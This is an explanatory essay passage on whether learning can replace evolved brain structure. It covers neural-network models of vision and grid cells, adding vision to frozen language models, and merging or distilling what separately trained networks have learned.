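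In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the best layer of one network predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88. Squaring this gives about 77% of the explainable variance, far more than the 48.5% reported in 2014. But scores are difficult to compare across studies because they also depend on the pictures, the recording sites and the method of correcting for noise.

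The plateau may mean that networks have stopped becoming more like brains, or that the test is too lenient to detect further improvement. Regression can combine hundreds or thousands of units, so quite different networks may all predict neural responses well. Different training goals can also lead to brain-like responses. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, a network that learned to predict upcoming input from the recent past developed responses like those in several visual areas. So a good match with neurons isn't enough to identify what the brain has been learning to do.

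### High scores and different ways of seeing

In 2022 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a high prediction score doesn't show that a network sees as people do, because the network and the brain could rely on different features. Many features go together in ordinary photographs. An elephant's outline appears with its wrinkled skin, so network units that respond to the skin can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the outline. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and pointed out that networks had done badly in many such experiments.

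In a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and had people and networks classify the pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time. Those of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, matched the shape only 22% of the time and the texture the other 78%.

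The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the category. The retrained network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Much larger networks trained on more pictures also favour shape more. In 2023, a Google transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape 87% of the time.

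In commentaries published with Bowers's paper, James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others replied that the field should add such experiments to its shared benchmarks, and that any rival theory should also be a model that can process a picture and make predictions. Another group, including Tal Golan and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, argued that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. On this view, when a network fails an experiment, the failure counts against that particular network and suggests what to change in the next one.

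That is a reasonable way to do science, but it limits what anyone can infer about brains from networks. If one network's failure doesn't count against networks in general, one network's high score can't count for them either. The replies also don't refute Bowers's narrower point, because a prediction score on ordinary photographs can't be used to tell which features a network uses.

Texture bias is a practical weakness because a network that recognises elephants by their skin may fail to recognise a drawing of an elephant. But researchers have greatly reduced the bias by changing how they train networks, without building in any knowledge of shape.

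### Grid cells

Navigation seemed to offer a clearer case of learning that produced a brain-like structure. Researchers discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at any of a set of places that form a lattice across the floor, each surrounded by six others in a hexagon. A rodent's grid cells fall into a handful of groups. Cells in the same group have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. The spacing differs between groups, often by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next. Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire in just one or a few places.

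Grid cells help an animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. This is called path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice became worse at path integration after researchers disrupted their grid cells but left other cells that respond to location intact.

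A simplified example shows why a repeating pattern is useful. Suppose an animal walks along a corridor, and two groups of cells, one of three and one of four, each fire in turn, one cell per step, before starting again. If the first cell in each group fires at step 0, the third cell of the first group and the second cell of the other fire at step 5. Each step from 0 to 11 has a different combination, so seven cells can distinguish 12 positions. Updating the position is also easy, because a step forward always moves the activity to the next cell in each group.

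The grid-cell circuit is so regular that it looks like a good candidate for evolved structure. Theorists had built working models of it by setting the connections between cells by hand. If a network developed grid cells just by learning path integration, learning could apparently replace the evolved circuit.

### Networks that developed grids

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) reported finding grid-like units in a network they had trained to work out its position in a virtual arena, mainly from its own velocity. DeepMind, the company behind the study, announced that the units had "spontaneously emerged". That same year, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found grid-like responses in another kind of network, although many of their grids were square.

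*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most grid-like units in the DeepMind network were no more hexagonal than smoothed random noise. When the researchers removed a wall of the arena, the network could not track its position beyond the old boundary.

Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal grids in a simpler network. They prevented the units from having negative activity, since a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. They also changed the outputs that the network had to produce. These outputs imitated place cells, and the simplest version is a smooth bump that is highest at one place and falls off with distance. Sorscher and colleagues instead subtracted a wider bump from a narrower one. At a distance *d* from the preferred place, an output of this kind has the value

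a·exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − b·exp(−d²/2σ₂²), with σ₂ larger than σ₁,

where a and b are the heights of the two bumps and σ₁ and σ₂ are their widths. With suitable heights, the result is a peak surrounded by a ring of negative values.

The ring matters because it gives the output a characteristic spacing, which a plain bump lacks. A network can reproduce such outputs most efficiently with wave-like patterns of about that spacing, and three sets of waves running at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice. The patterns that formed depended on both changes:

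| Place-cell outputs | Negative activity or connections | Pattern in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Wide bumps | Allowed | Square grids |
| Peaks with a negative ring | Allowed | Irregular patches |
| Peaks with a negative ring | Not allowed | Hexagonal grids |

Three architectures gave these results. One of them did no path integration, which suggests that something other than that task produced the hexagons.

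### The test with 11,000 networks

In their 2022 paper *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the 2018 studies and an earlier version of Sorscher's work. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, training method and form of the outputs. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grids, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the test.

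Networks that reported their position as coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks whose outputs were plain bumps. Grids developed only when each output had a central peak surrounded by a negative ring, and only with some versions of that shape. The earlier papers described subtracting one bump from another of equal height, but bumps of equal height cancel at the preferred place and leave no peak. The code rescaled the bumps before subtracting them, and networks trained on outputs that followed the written description instead did not develop grids. In a search through other combinations of heights close to the rescaled version, one run out of 1,086 did better than the rescaled outputs, and two repeats of that run from different random starting points failed.

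The outputs also determined the grids' spacing, which grew with the width the programmer chose for the bumps. Almost every network had only one spacing, whereas animals have several. The areas where real place cells fire vary in size, and many cells fire in more than one place. When the researchers gave the outputs this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grids.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete concluded that researchers had, in effect, built the grids into what the networks were trained to produce. They thought it very unlikely that researchers would have predicted grid cells from such networks if no one had already discovered them in animals.

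### The response from Sorscher and colleagues

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory had already explained this pattern. They wrote that hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". If they are right, the many networks without grids don't count against the theory, because those networks lacked the conditions it requires.

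Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this is a theory of outputs, not path integration, because the right outputs can produce grids in a network that receives no information about movement. Sorscher and colleagues had reported that the width of the bumps made little difference, but had tried only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. When Schaeffer's group tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, grids often disappeared. Sorscher's group had also released code in which plain bumps led to square lattices, but this network relied on a high rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. When Schaeffer's group used little or no dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked its position.

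The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Sorscher's 2023 paper states that outputs with a surrounding negative ring are essential, but its highlights leave them out and state only that networks trained on path integration with nonnegative activity develop hexagonal grids. Schaeffer's criticism of that presentation is fair. The outputs may also be unrealistic, because place cells do not appear to have such a ring. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concludes that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

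The dispute also raised a new doubt about prediction scores. An earlier study had found that networks of this type predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as other mice did, even though the networks had only one grid spacing. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggested that some networks score well because their activity is more varied, which gives the regression more to work with. They measured this variety with the participation ratio,

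(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction in the network's activity. Ten equal directions give a ratio of 10. If one direction has 90% of the variation and another has the rest, the ratio is only about 1.2. Networks with higher ratios had higher scores, and two other research groups found the same relationship in monkey vision and human hearing. The correlation is suggestive but doesn't prove that the high scores are misleading, because networks with more varied activity might also be better models.

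### What grid cells require

Dorrell and Whittington argue in their review that each side is partly right. With suitable outputs, a network can produce hexagonal patterns without path integration, as Schaeffer and colleagues maintained. But the lattices of different units then point in different directions, whereas in an animal the lattices within a group are aligned. When the network also has to do path integration, its lattices line up. This makes sense because a step north can move the activity to the same next cell everywhere only if all the lattices have the same orientation.

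To explain why animals have several groups, Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best way to represent position with few neurons and no negative activity. The answer depended on how they scored a representation. A linear score keeps rising as the representation further separates places that are already easy to tell apart, whereas a nonlinear score rises only when it separates places that are still easy to confuse.

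| Score | Best representation without path integration | Best representation with path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One group of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several groups of grid cells |

They know of only two models, their own and one by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which several aligned groups emerge as the best solution without being built in. When there were enough neurons to cover every location separately, place cells were best in all four cases.

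Trained networks also seem to track position differently from animals. In animals, neurons that combine a grid pattern with a preferred direction of movement appear to shift activity from one grid cell to the next. In standard trained networks, units with striped patterns track position, and the network can still do this without its grid units.

### When a resemblance is evidence about learning

A resemblance between a network and a brain can show that learning can replace evolved structure only if learning produced the resemblance. Cichy and colleagues showed this for part of the match in vision by including an untrained network for comparison. Most of the grid studies needed a comparison between networks that learned the same task with different outputs. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete made that comparison and found that the hexagons depended on the outputs. The case for learning is stronger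 when a feature appears across many reasonable designs that share a task and the network needs that feature to perform it. Specialised face units meet the second condition better than grid units do, because switching off the face units impaired face recognition.

A supporter of the universal learning hypothesis could reply that evolution might have supplied the training targets for grid cells, as it may have for faces. But the explanation for grid cells would then include something innate.

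The same experiments count against the critics' view that machines need the brain's circuits. Thousands of networks learned to track their position without developing grid cells. The arena was small, however, and grid cells may be more useful to an animal that has to cover long distances with a limited number of neurons. If so, grid cells make up for a shortage of neurons that a machine with plenty of units may not have.

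## Connecting an image network to a language model

Most of the networks compared with brains so far handled one kind of input, whereas a person combines sight, hearing and language. Sublime argues that neural networks can't become general in this way because their input layers are fixed. Developers test this claim whenever they add vision to a language model that has only processed text.

### The fixed-input argument

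A network receives everything through its input layer and acts only through its output layer, and both are part of its fixed architecture. If either one changes, Sublime writes, "the training must basically be done all over again from scratch". For example, adding an input for smell to the lemon-and-lime network would require new connections with untrained weights.

The restriction applies to all the early layers that extract features for later ones, not just the first. Sublime gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It might accept a medical scan in the right format but lack the layers needed to find what matters in it. Training on cats and dogs narrows its range further.

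Sublime also considers training an encoder separately and building it into a larger network as a remedy. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input such as an image into a representation. But its architecture and training fix the features it extracts, so Sublime considers it as much a limitation as the input layer. Developers might reuse some of the old network's knowledge, but they would still have to retrain the altered network from scratch on newly prepared examples. Sublime concludes that a network cannot acquire some human abilities, however long it trains.

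### From a picture to word-like vectors

A language model divides text into tokens and looks up each token in a table, which gives a vector, or list of numbers. All the later layers work on these vectors, so a vector from another source can go through the same calculations if it has the right length.

This makes it possible to add vision without rebuilding the language model:

1. An image encoder that has already learned from pictures divides a new picture into small squares and produces a vector for each.
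2. A small network, the connector, converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors.
3. The converted vectors enter the language model in front of the vectors for some text, such as "A picture of".
4. The language model predicts the next word, just as it does for text alone.

Developers train the connector on pictures with captions. They compare the words the language model predicts with the real caption, and backpropagation carries the error back through the language model to the connector. Only the connector's weights change, while the encoder and the language model are kept fixed, or "frozen".

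The simplest connector is a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers. If the encoder produces 1,024 numbers per square and the language model's word vectors have 4,096, the connector needs

1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights.

That is about 0.06% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight language model. The same connector is used for every square, so a picture with more squares doesn't need a larger connector.

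### Early experiments with frozen models

In an early experiment, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, froze a language model with 7 billion weights. They trained an image encoder from random weights on about three million captioned pictures, and mapped its output linearly to two vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. They tested the combined system, *Frozen*, on questions about pictures, a task it had not been trained on. In some tests the prompt included one or four solved examples, but no weights changed.

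| Version | Correct with no examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Language model frozen, pictures blacked out | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model also retrained | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training from scratch, which Sublime considers unavoidable, gave the worst result. The captions contained far less text than the language model's original training data, and a system trained only on captions never learned to answer questions. Retraining the existing language model on the captions also hurt performance.

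But *Frozen* made little use of the pictures. The version with blacked-out pictures scored only two to five points lower by guessing from the question. A specialised system of the time, trained on questions of this kind, scored 73.8%. More strikingly, knowledge from text carried over to pictures. In one selected example, *Frozen* named the Wright brothers when shown a photograph of an aeroplane and asked who invented it. The captions in its training data had general words in place of names, so this fact must have come from the language model's earlier training on text.

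In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze the encoder as well and trained only the connector, a linear map. Their language model had 6 billion weights and word vectors of 4,096 numbers. One of their encoders, BEIT, produced 1,024 numbers per square, so its connector was the same size as the one calculated above.

The encoders differed in how much their training involved language. BEIT learned to predict hidden parts of pictures, without any labels. NF-ResNet learned to sort pictures into named categories, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. The caption scores in the table measure how closely the generated captions match ones people wrote. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether captions for animal photographs named the right animal.

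| Encoder | Caption score | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet with random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 43% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% |

With CLIP, the linear map scored higher than a comparison system (47.5) that also trained the encoder and added trainable parts to the language model. BEIT's failures support part of Sublime's argument. When a caption based on BEIT named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one, because BEIT's representations captured properties such as living in water better than they separated species. A connector can't restore a distinction that the encoder has not made. But further training BEIT on category labels raised its caption score to 51.0 without any change to the language model.

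### Whether pictures, sounds and words meet inside a model

A model can more easily apply what it learned from text to pictures if it represents a picture of a duck and the word "duck" similarly. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 pictures with their own captions and with captions of other pictures. In the middle layers of two models, the representations of pictures were closer to those of their own captions, although training had not directly rewarded this. An audio model gave the same result with ten-second recordings and labels such as "duck quacking".

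Wu and colleagues tested whether the models used this similarity or whether it was only a by-product. They gave a model pictures containing two colours and replaced its internal representation of one colour with a vector based on the word for a third. They could then reliably get the model to name the third colour when they asked which colours were in the picture. They also used the names of other animals to change which animal the sound model identified. So words, pictures and sounds shared at least some of the representations that determined the answers.

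In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) investigated where in the language model this match begins. They ran nearly three million captions through each language model and stored the representations of words in their context. For each picture vector, they found the five closest words. One square of a picture, for instance, matched "clocks" in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". A separate AI model judged whether any of the five words suited the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers examined, 68% of picture vectors had a suitable match. In nine of these models, the researchers had trained only the connector, and replacing it with a linear map made no substantial difference.

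As soon as picture vectors entered the language model, they resembled its middle-layer representations of words. By the middle layers, a word's representation reflects the sentence around it, so the connector seems to produce vectors closer to words in context than to words on their own. This helps to explain why *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found a poor match when it compared incoming picture vectors with the table of single-word vectors. The similarities were only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, and the paper concluded that the language model translates pictures into words as they pass through its layers. Krojer and colleagues also found a poor match when they used single-word vectors for comparison, with suitable matches for only 32% of picture vectors.

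A different method also suggests that text and image representations match early in the model. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), researchers took the representation of a written concept, such as "Jupiter", from Google's Gemma 3 and adjusted an image until its representation matched. When they did this at the first layer, more than half of the images had recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season.

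Even so, the model may not use the picture immediately. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that early layers mainly build up the meaning of the text, while picture representations change little and the model does not draw on them until later layers. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the matches they found affect a model's answers.

Some newer systems, called omni models, connect encoders for both pictures and sound to one language model. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, tested three of them on multiple-choice questions, presenting the same content either as a picture or as a recording. The models often gave different answers to the two versions. Cho and Park could read the chosen answer from a small part of the internal representation with 94% to almost 100% accuracy. Disturbing this part for only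 one version made the answers diverge, but they mostly still agreed when it was disturbed in the same way for both. Pictures and sound therefore feed into a common representation of the answer.

Other developers train a model on several kinds of input from the start. Meta's Chameleon, the model in the colour experiment, learned from text and pictures together, and Google trained its Gemini models jointly on text, pictures, sound and video. Developers don't have to attach vision to such a model later, but they would still have to add any sense they left out of the original training.

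### What these models still fail to see

Early models often failed at simple visual tasks. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked four leading models questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged 58% accuracy. As recently as January 2026, the best model that Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested in *BabyVision* scored 49.7% on basic visual puzzles, compared with 94.1% for adults.

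Scores have since risen sharply. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six leading models on 55 sets of visual tasks in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on most of them.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
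| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

On these tests, the best model reasons about space almost as well as people do, but it is much weaker at exact measurement. When it reconstructed a three-dimensional scene from several pictures, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised system.

Models still fall well short of people on harder tests. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that three people had independently answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the remaining questions within three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Because of this filtering, the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary pictures, but they show that the best models still fail to see some things that people see easily.

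Models also have trouble acting on what they see. The puzzles in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) include moving an on-screen sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. When the strongest models failed, it was usually because they misread the screen. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test that includes the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the nine best models scored 62% to 90% on vision and 83% to 98% on mathematics and algorithms.

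Better reasoning alone would not correct most of these mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures on intuitive visual problems and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture implied but did not show.

The encoder is sometimes at fault. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) found that spatial direction was consistently the hardest to recover of the relations it tested in CLIP's representations. In other cases the encoder supplies the information and the language model fails to use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that their encoders' representations contained enough information to solve the tasks with circles and lines. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on solutions to their puzzles while keeping its image encoder frozen, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.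 The encoder must therefore already have been supplying useful spatial information, and for those puzzles at least, it was not the main obstacle.

### Sensory areas and shared areas in the brain

Wu and colleagues took the term "semantic hub" from a theory of the brain. In that theory, sensory areas such as the visual and auditory cortex are spokes that send information to a hub in the anterior temporal lobe, on the side of the brain towards the front. The hub combines, for example, what a duck looks like, how it sounds and what the word "duck" means. An omni model has a similar arrangement, with an encoder for each sense and a shared language model. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), representations of speech and text tend to converge in deeper layers, while early layers remain specialised for each kind of input.

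These models therefore have separate machinery for each sense, contrary to what some critics say about neural networks. Each encoder is a learned module, although people decide which encoders to include and where to connect them. This doesn't show that general intelligence needs separate modules for each sense. Developers often choose this design because they can reuse existing networks, whereas Chameleon turns both text and pictures into tokens and processes them in one network.

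The resemblance to the brain is also limited. Babies can tell shapes apart and follow moving objects months before they speak, whereas a frozen language model has finished learning language before it receives its first picture. The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets changed in response to signals from the eye, but a frozen language model stays fixed, so only the connector adapts. In the simplest version, information flows only from the encoder to the language model. The encoder therefore processes a picture in the same way whether the question is about the number of eggs or the colour of the box, while a person can look again with the question in mind.

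### What adding a sense still requires

The experiments with frozen models refute Sublime's claim that a new kind of input requires retraining from scratch. The input layer fixes the length of the vectors a language model can accept, but not what they represent. A model with a fixed output layer can also perform many kinds of action, because text can encode them. In *TuringSpace*, models move objects by writing commands for clicks and drags. Sublime's medical example no longer holds in general either. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on understanding medical images, while the best earlier system in the comparison scored 81.5. However, GPT-6 Astra scored only 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, which shows that a model can accept a kind of image without interpreting it well.

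Sublime is right that adding a sense takes new training. Someone has to supply an encoder, collect examples that pair the new input with text, and train at least a connector. Training only the connector may not be enough for good results. Captions from Krojer and colleagues' nine models averaged 6.0 out of 10, while those from Qwen2-VL, a publicly available model with more extensive training, scored 8.5. The encoder also limits what information about a picture reaches the language model.

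People face similar limits. The blind participants who learned to recognise drawings by ear needed a special device and hours of training. Nobody can see ultraviolet light without an instrument that converts it into something visible. So human-level general intelligence can't require the ability to take in every new kind of signal without help.

But those participants learned by using the device, with the same brain they used for everything else. A model with fixed weights can use examples in its prompt, as *Frozen* did, but it can't train its own connector when someone plugs in a new sensor. A more flexible input layer would not remove this limit on how models learn after their developers finish training them.

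## Whether two networks can exchange what they have learned

A short period of training can connect an image encoder to a language model. The critics' claim about shared features raises the harder problem of whether two networks can pass what they have learned to each other without a common design supplied by evolution.

### The argument about the apple

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts how quickly AI might improve. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. The two men disagreed about whether AIs could trade "cognitive content", meaning learned concepts and skills as opposed to raw data. If they could, improvements would spread and many systems would advance together; otherwise, one AI might pull far ahead of the rest.

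Yudkowsky expected AIs to have difficulty trading what they had learned. Suppose two AIs with the same program both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". They could begin to build a common language by looking at the same apple and identifying the concept they both have in mind. He expected AIs with different architectures to have much more trouble. He pointed out that a programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not a set of ready-made chess concepts to plug into a new program. He made an exception for similar AIs designed to trade with each other.

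Hanson replied that most technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on a standard. He said academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial developers would have reason to do so. He thought people who started from scratch would rarely beat a group that pooled its improvements.

The 2023 blog post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with later events and called Hanson "the clear winner" on this point. By then most developers used neural networks, very often with the same architecture, the transformer. They reused trained encoders in new systems and merged image generators by averaging their weights. The post acknowledged that people were doing this and that AI systems were not yet exchanging content themselves.

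Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Yudkowsky had been right. One wrote that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible", apart from training one on the other's output. Another said developers mostly retrained their systems without reusing anything. Someone answered that averaging also works for language models with a common starting point and early training. The first commenter replied that this condition excludes the vast majority of pairs. Another commenter doubted that anyone could train two transformers on different facts and then easily give each one the other's knowledge.

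### Why averaging two good networks can fail

A small example shows the difficulty. Network A has one input, two middle units and one output. The weights into the middle units are 1 and −1, and the weights from them to the output are also 1 and −1. The middle units pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero.

For an input of 3, the first middle unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For an input of −2, the middle units give 0 and 2, and the output is −2. The network always returns its input. Network B is the same network with its two middle units swapped, so it also returns its input.

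| Network | Weights into middle units | Weights to output | Output for 3 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after reordering B | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 | −2 |

Averaging the two networks' weights destroys the skill they both had. The first middle unit handles positive numbers in A and negative numbers in B, so the average combines weights that do opposite jobs. Putting B's units in the same order as A's before averaging solves the problem completely.

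Larger networks can differ in far more ways. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three such layers has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions, compared with at most about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Training produces one of these versions by chance. Separately trained networks may also have learned different features, and then no reordering would make them identical.

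This is the simplest form of Yudkowsky's apple problem, in which two networks have the same architecture and behaviour but incompatible internal codes. Translating between the codes is not necessarily hard.

### Averaging versions of one base model

The easiest way to share what a network has learned is to copy its weights. The copy has all the original's abilities and can be used on any computer that can run the architecture. But copying doesn't combine the knowledge of two networks, because if network A's weights replace network B's, B loses whatever only it had learned.

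Averaging the weights of several networks can combine them if they are versions of one base model. Fine-tuning, which means training a base model further, usually changes its weights only slightly, so each unit keeps roughly the same role in every version. Researchers often picture a landscape in which each location is a set of weights and the height is the network's error. Versions of one base model tend to lie in the same valley, so the average of their weights also has low error. Separately trained networks usually lie in different valleys with a ridge between them, so their average usually has higher error.

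In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, to sort photographs into categories. The versions differed in settings such as step size and length of training. The researchers averaged the weights of all 72. They also tried adding versions to the average one at a time, keeping each only if it didn't reduce accuracy on photographs they had set aside. They tested both averaged networks on ordinary photographs and on harder collections that included sketches and objects in unusual positions.

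| Method | Ordinary photographs | Harder collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best single version | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Average of all versions | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Average of selected versions | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Versions run separately and their answers combined | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The selective average was nearly as accurate as running the versions separately, but needed only as much computing power as one network. With a much larger base model, the average reached 90.94% accuracy, a record at the time, compared with 90.78% for the best single version. These gains are small, as expected when every version has learned the same task from the same photographs.

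Combining different skills is closer to what Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. For each task they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights, which gave a list of changes called a task vector. They then added several task vectors to the base model:

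new weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors),

where λ is a number they chose by testing on separate data. If a base weight of 0.50 became 0.53 after training on cars and 0.49 after training on traffic signs, the changes are +0.03 and −0.01. With λ = 1, the new weight is 0.52.

A model with two added skills kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and one with all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, which may explain why they interfered so little. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that the internal features of a model with two task vectors are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one each.

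Subtraction works too. Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

They also tried skills that other people had trained. They found 427 compatible versions of the language model T5 on a public website and tested whether adding any of their task vectors would improve T5 models fine-tuned on four tasks. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, but the improvement came from the kind of content that Yudkowsky said no one could get off the shelf in 2008.

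Averaging and adding are crude ways to transfer particular pieces of knowledge. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) notes that merging gives little control over specific concepts, and tries to separate what two fine-tuned models share from what is unique to each. The loss of almost 9% with eight skills suggests that a base model can't keep absorbing additions without some interference. But models with a common base avoid much of the apple problem, because they already had the same concepts before they learned anything separately.

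### Matching the units of separately trained networks

Networks that started from different random weights need a translation step before anyone can average them. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find an order for B's units that matches A's:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and pair the units that respond most alike.
2. Compare the weights directly and pair units with similar connections, without using any data.
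3. Search for the order that gives the merged network the lowest error, which takes far more computing power.

Comparing weights took seconds and worked nearly as well as the expensive search.

To measure success, they blended A and B in different proportions and found the blend with the highest error. The loss barrier is that error minus the average error of A and B. If both networks have an error of 0.2 and the worst blend has an error of 1.4, the barrier is 1.2. A barrier of zero means that no blend has a higher error than the average of A and B.

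On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On a set of small colour photographs, matching removed it for very wide networks, which have many units per layer, but not for networks of normal width. On ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied, matching reduced the barrier by 67%, which would leave about 0.4 in the example. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would do better there too. They also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering could connect, though ordinary training did not produce them.

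Another experiment tested whether matching could combine what two networks had learned from different data. The researchers divided photographs in 100 categories between the networks. One was trained on 80% of the examples from half of the categories and 20% from the other half, and the second was trained on the rest. Across all 100 categories, the merged network had a lower error than either original, on a measure that takes account of how confident a network is in its answers. But it didn't classify more photographs correctly, and a network trained on all the data did better.

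To merge more than two networks, Ainsworth and colleagues match each one to the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may itself be a poor network and proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one.

These results support Yudkowsky's view that separately trained networks use different codes, but they count against his expectation that translating between them would take a great deal of work. A program can find a good translation between simple image networks in seconds. The method only partly succeeded on ImageNet, so it isn't yet general, and the experiments did not include language models.

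### Distillation

Distillation transfers what a network has learned through its outputs rather than its internal codes. One network, the student, trains to produce the same outputs as another, the teacher. The two can have different architectures and sizes because the student develops its own way of representing what it learns.

In distillation, one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in a 2015 paper. A teacher that recognises handwritten digits outputs a probability for every digit, not just its best guess. It might give a particular 2 a small chance of being a 3 and a much smaller chance of being a 7. The student can learn from these probabilities which digits look alike, information that an ordinary label doesn't contain. A small network trained on ordinary labels made 146 errors on 10,000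 test digits, while the same network trained with the teacher's probabilities made 74 and the large teacher made 67.

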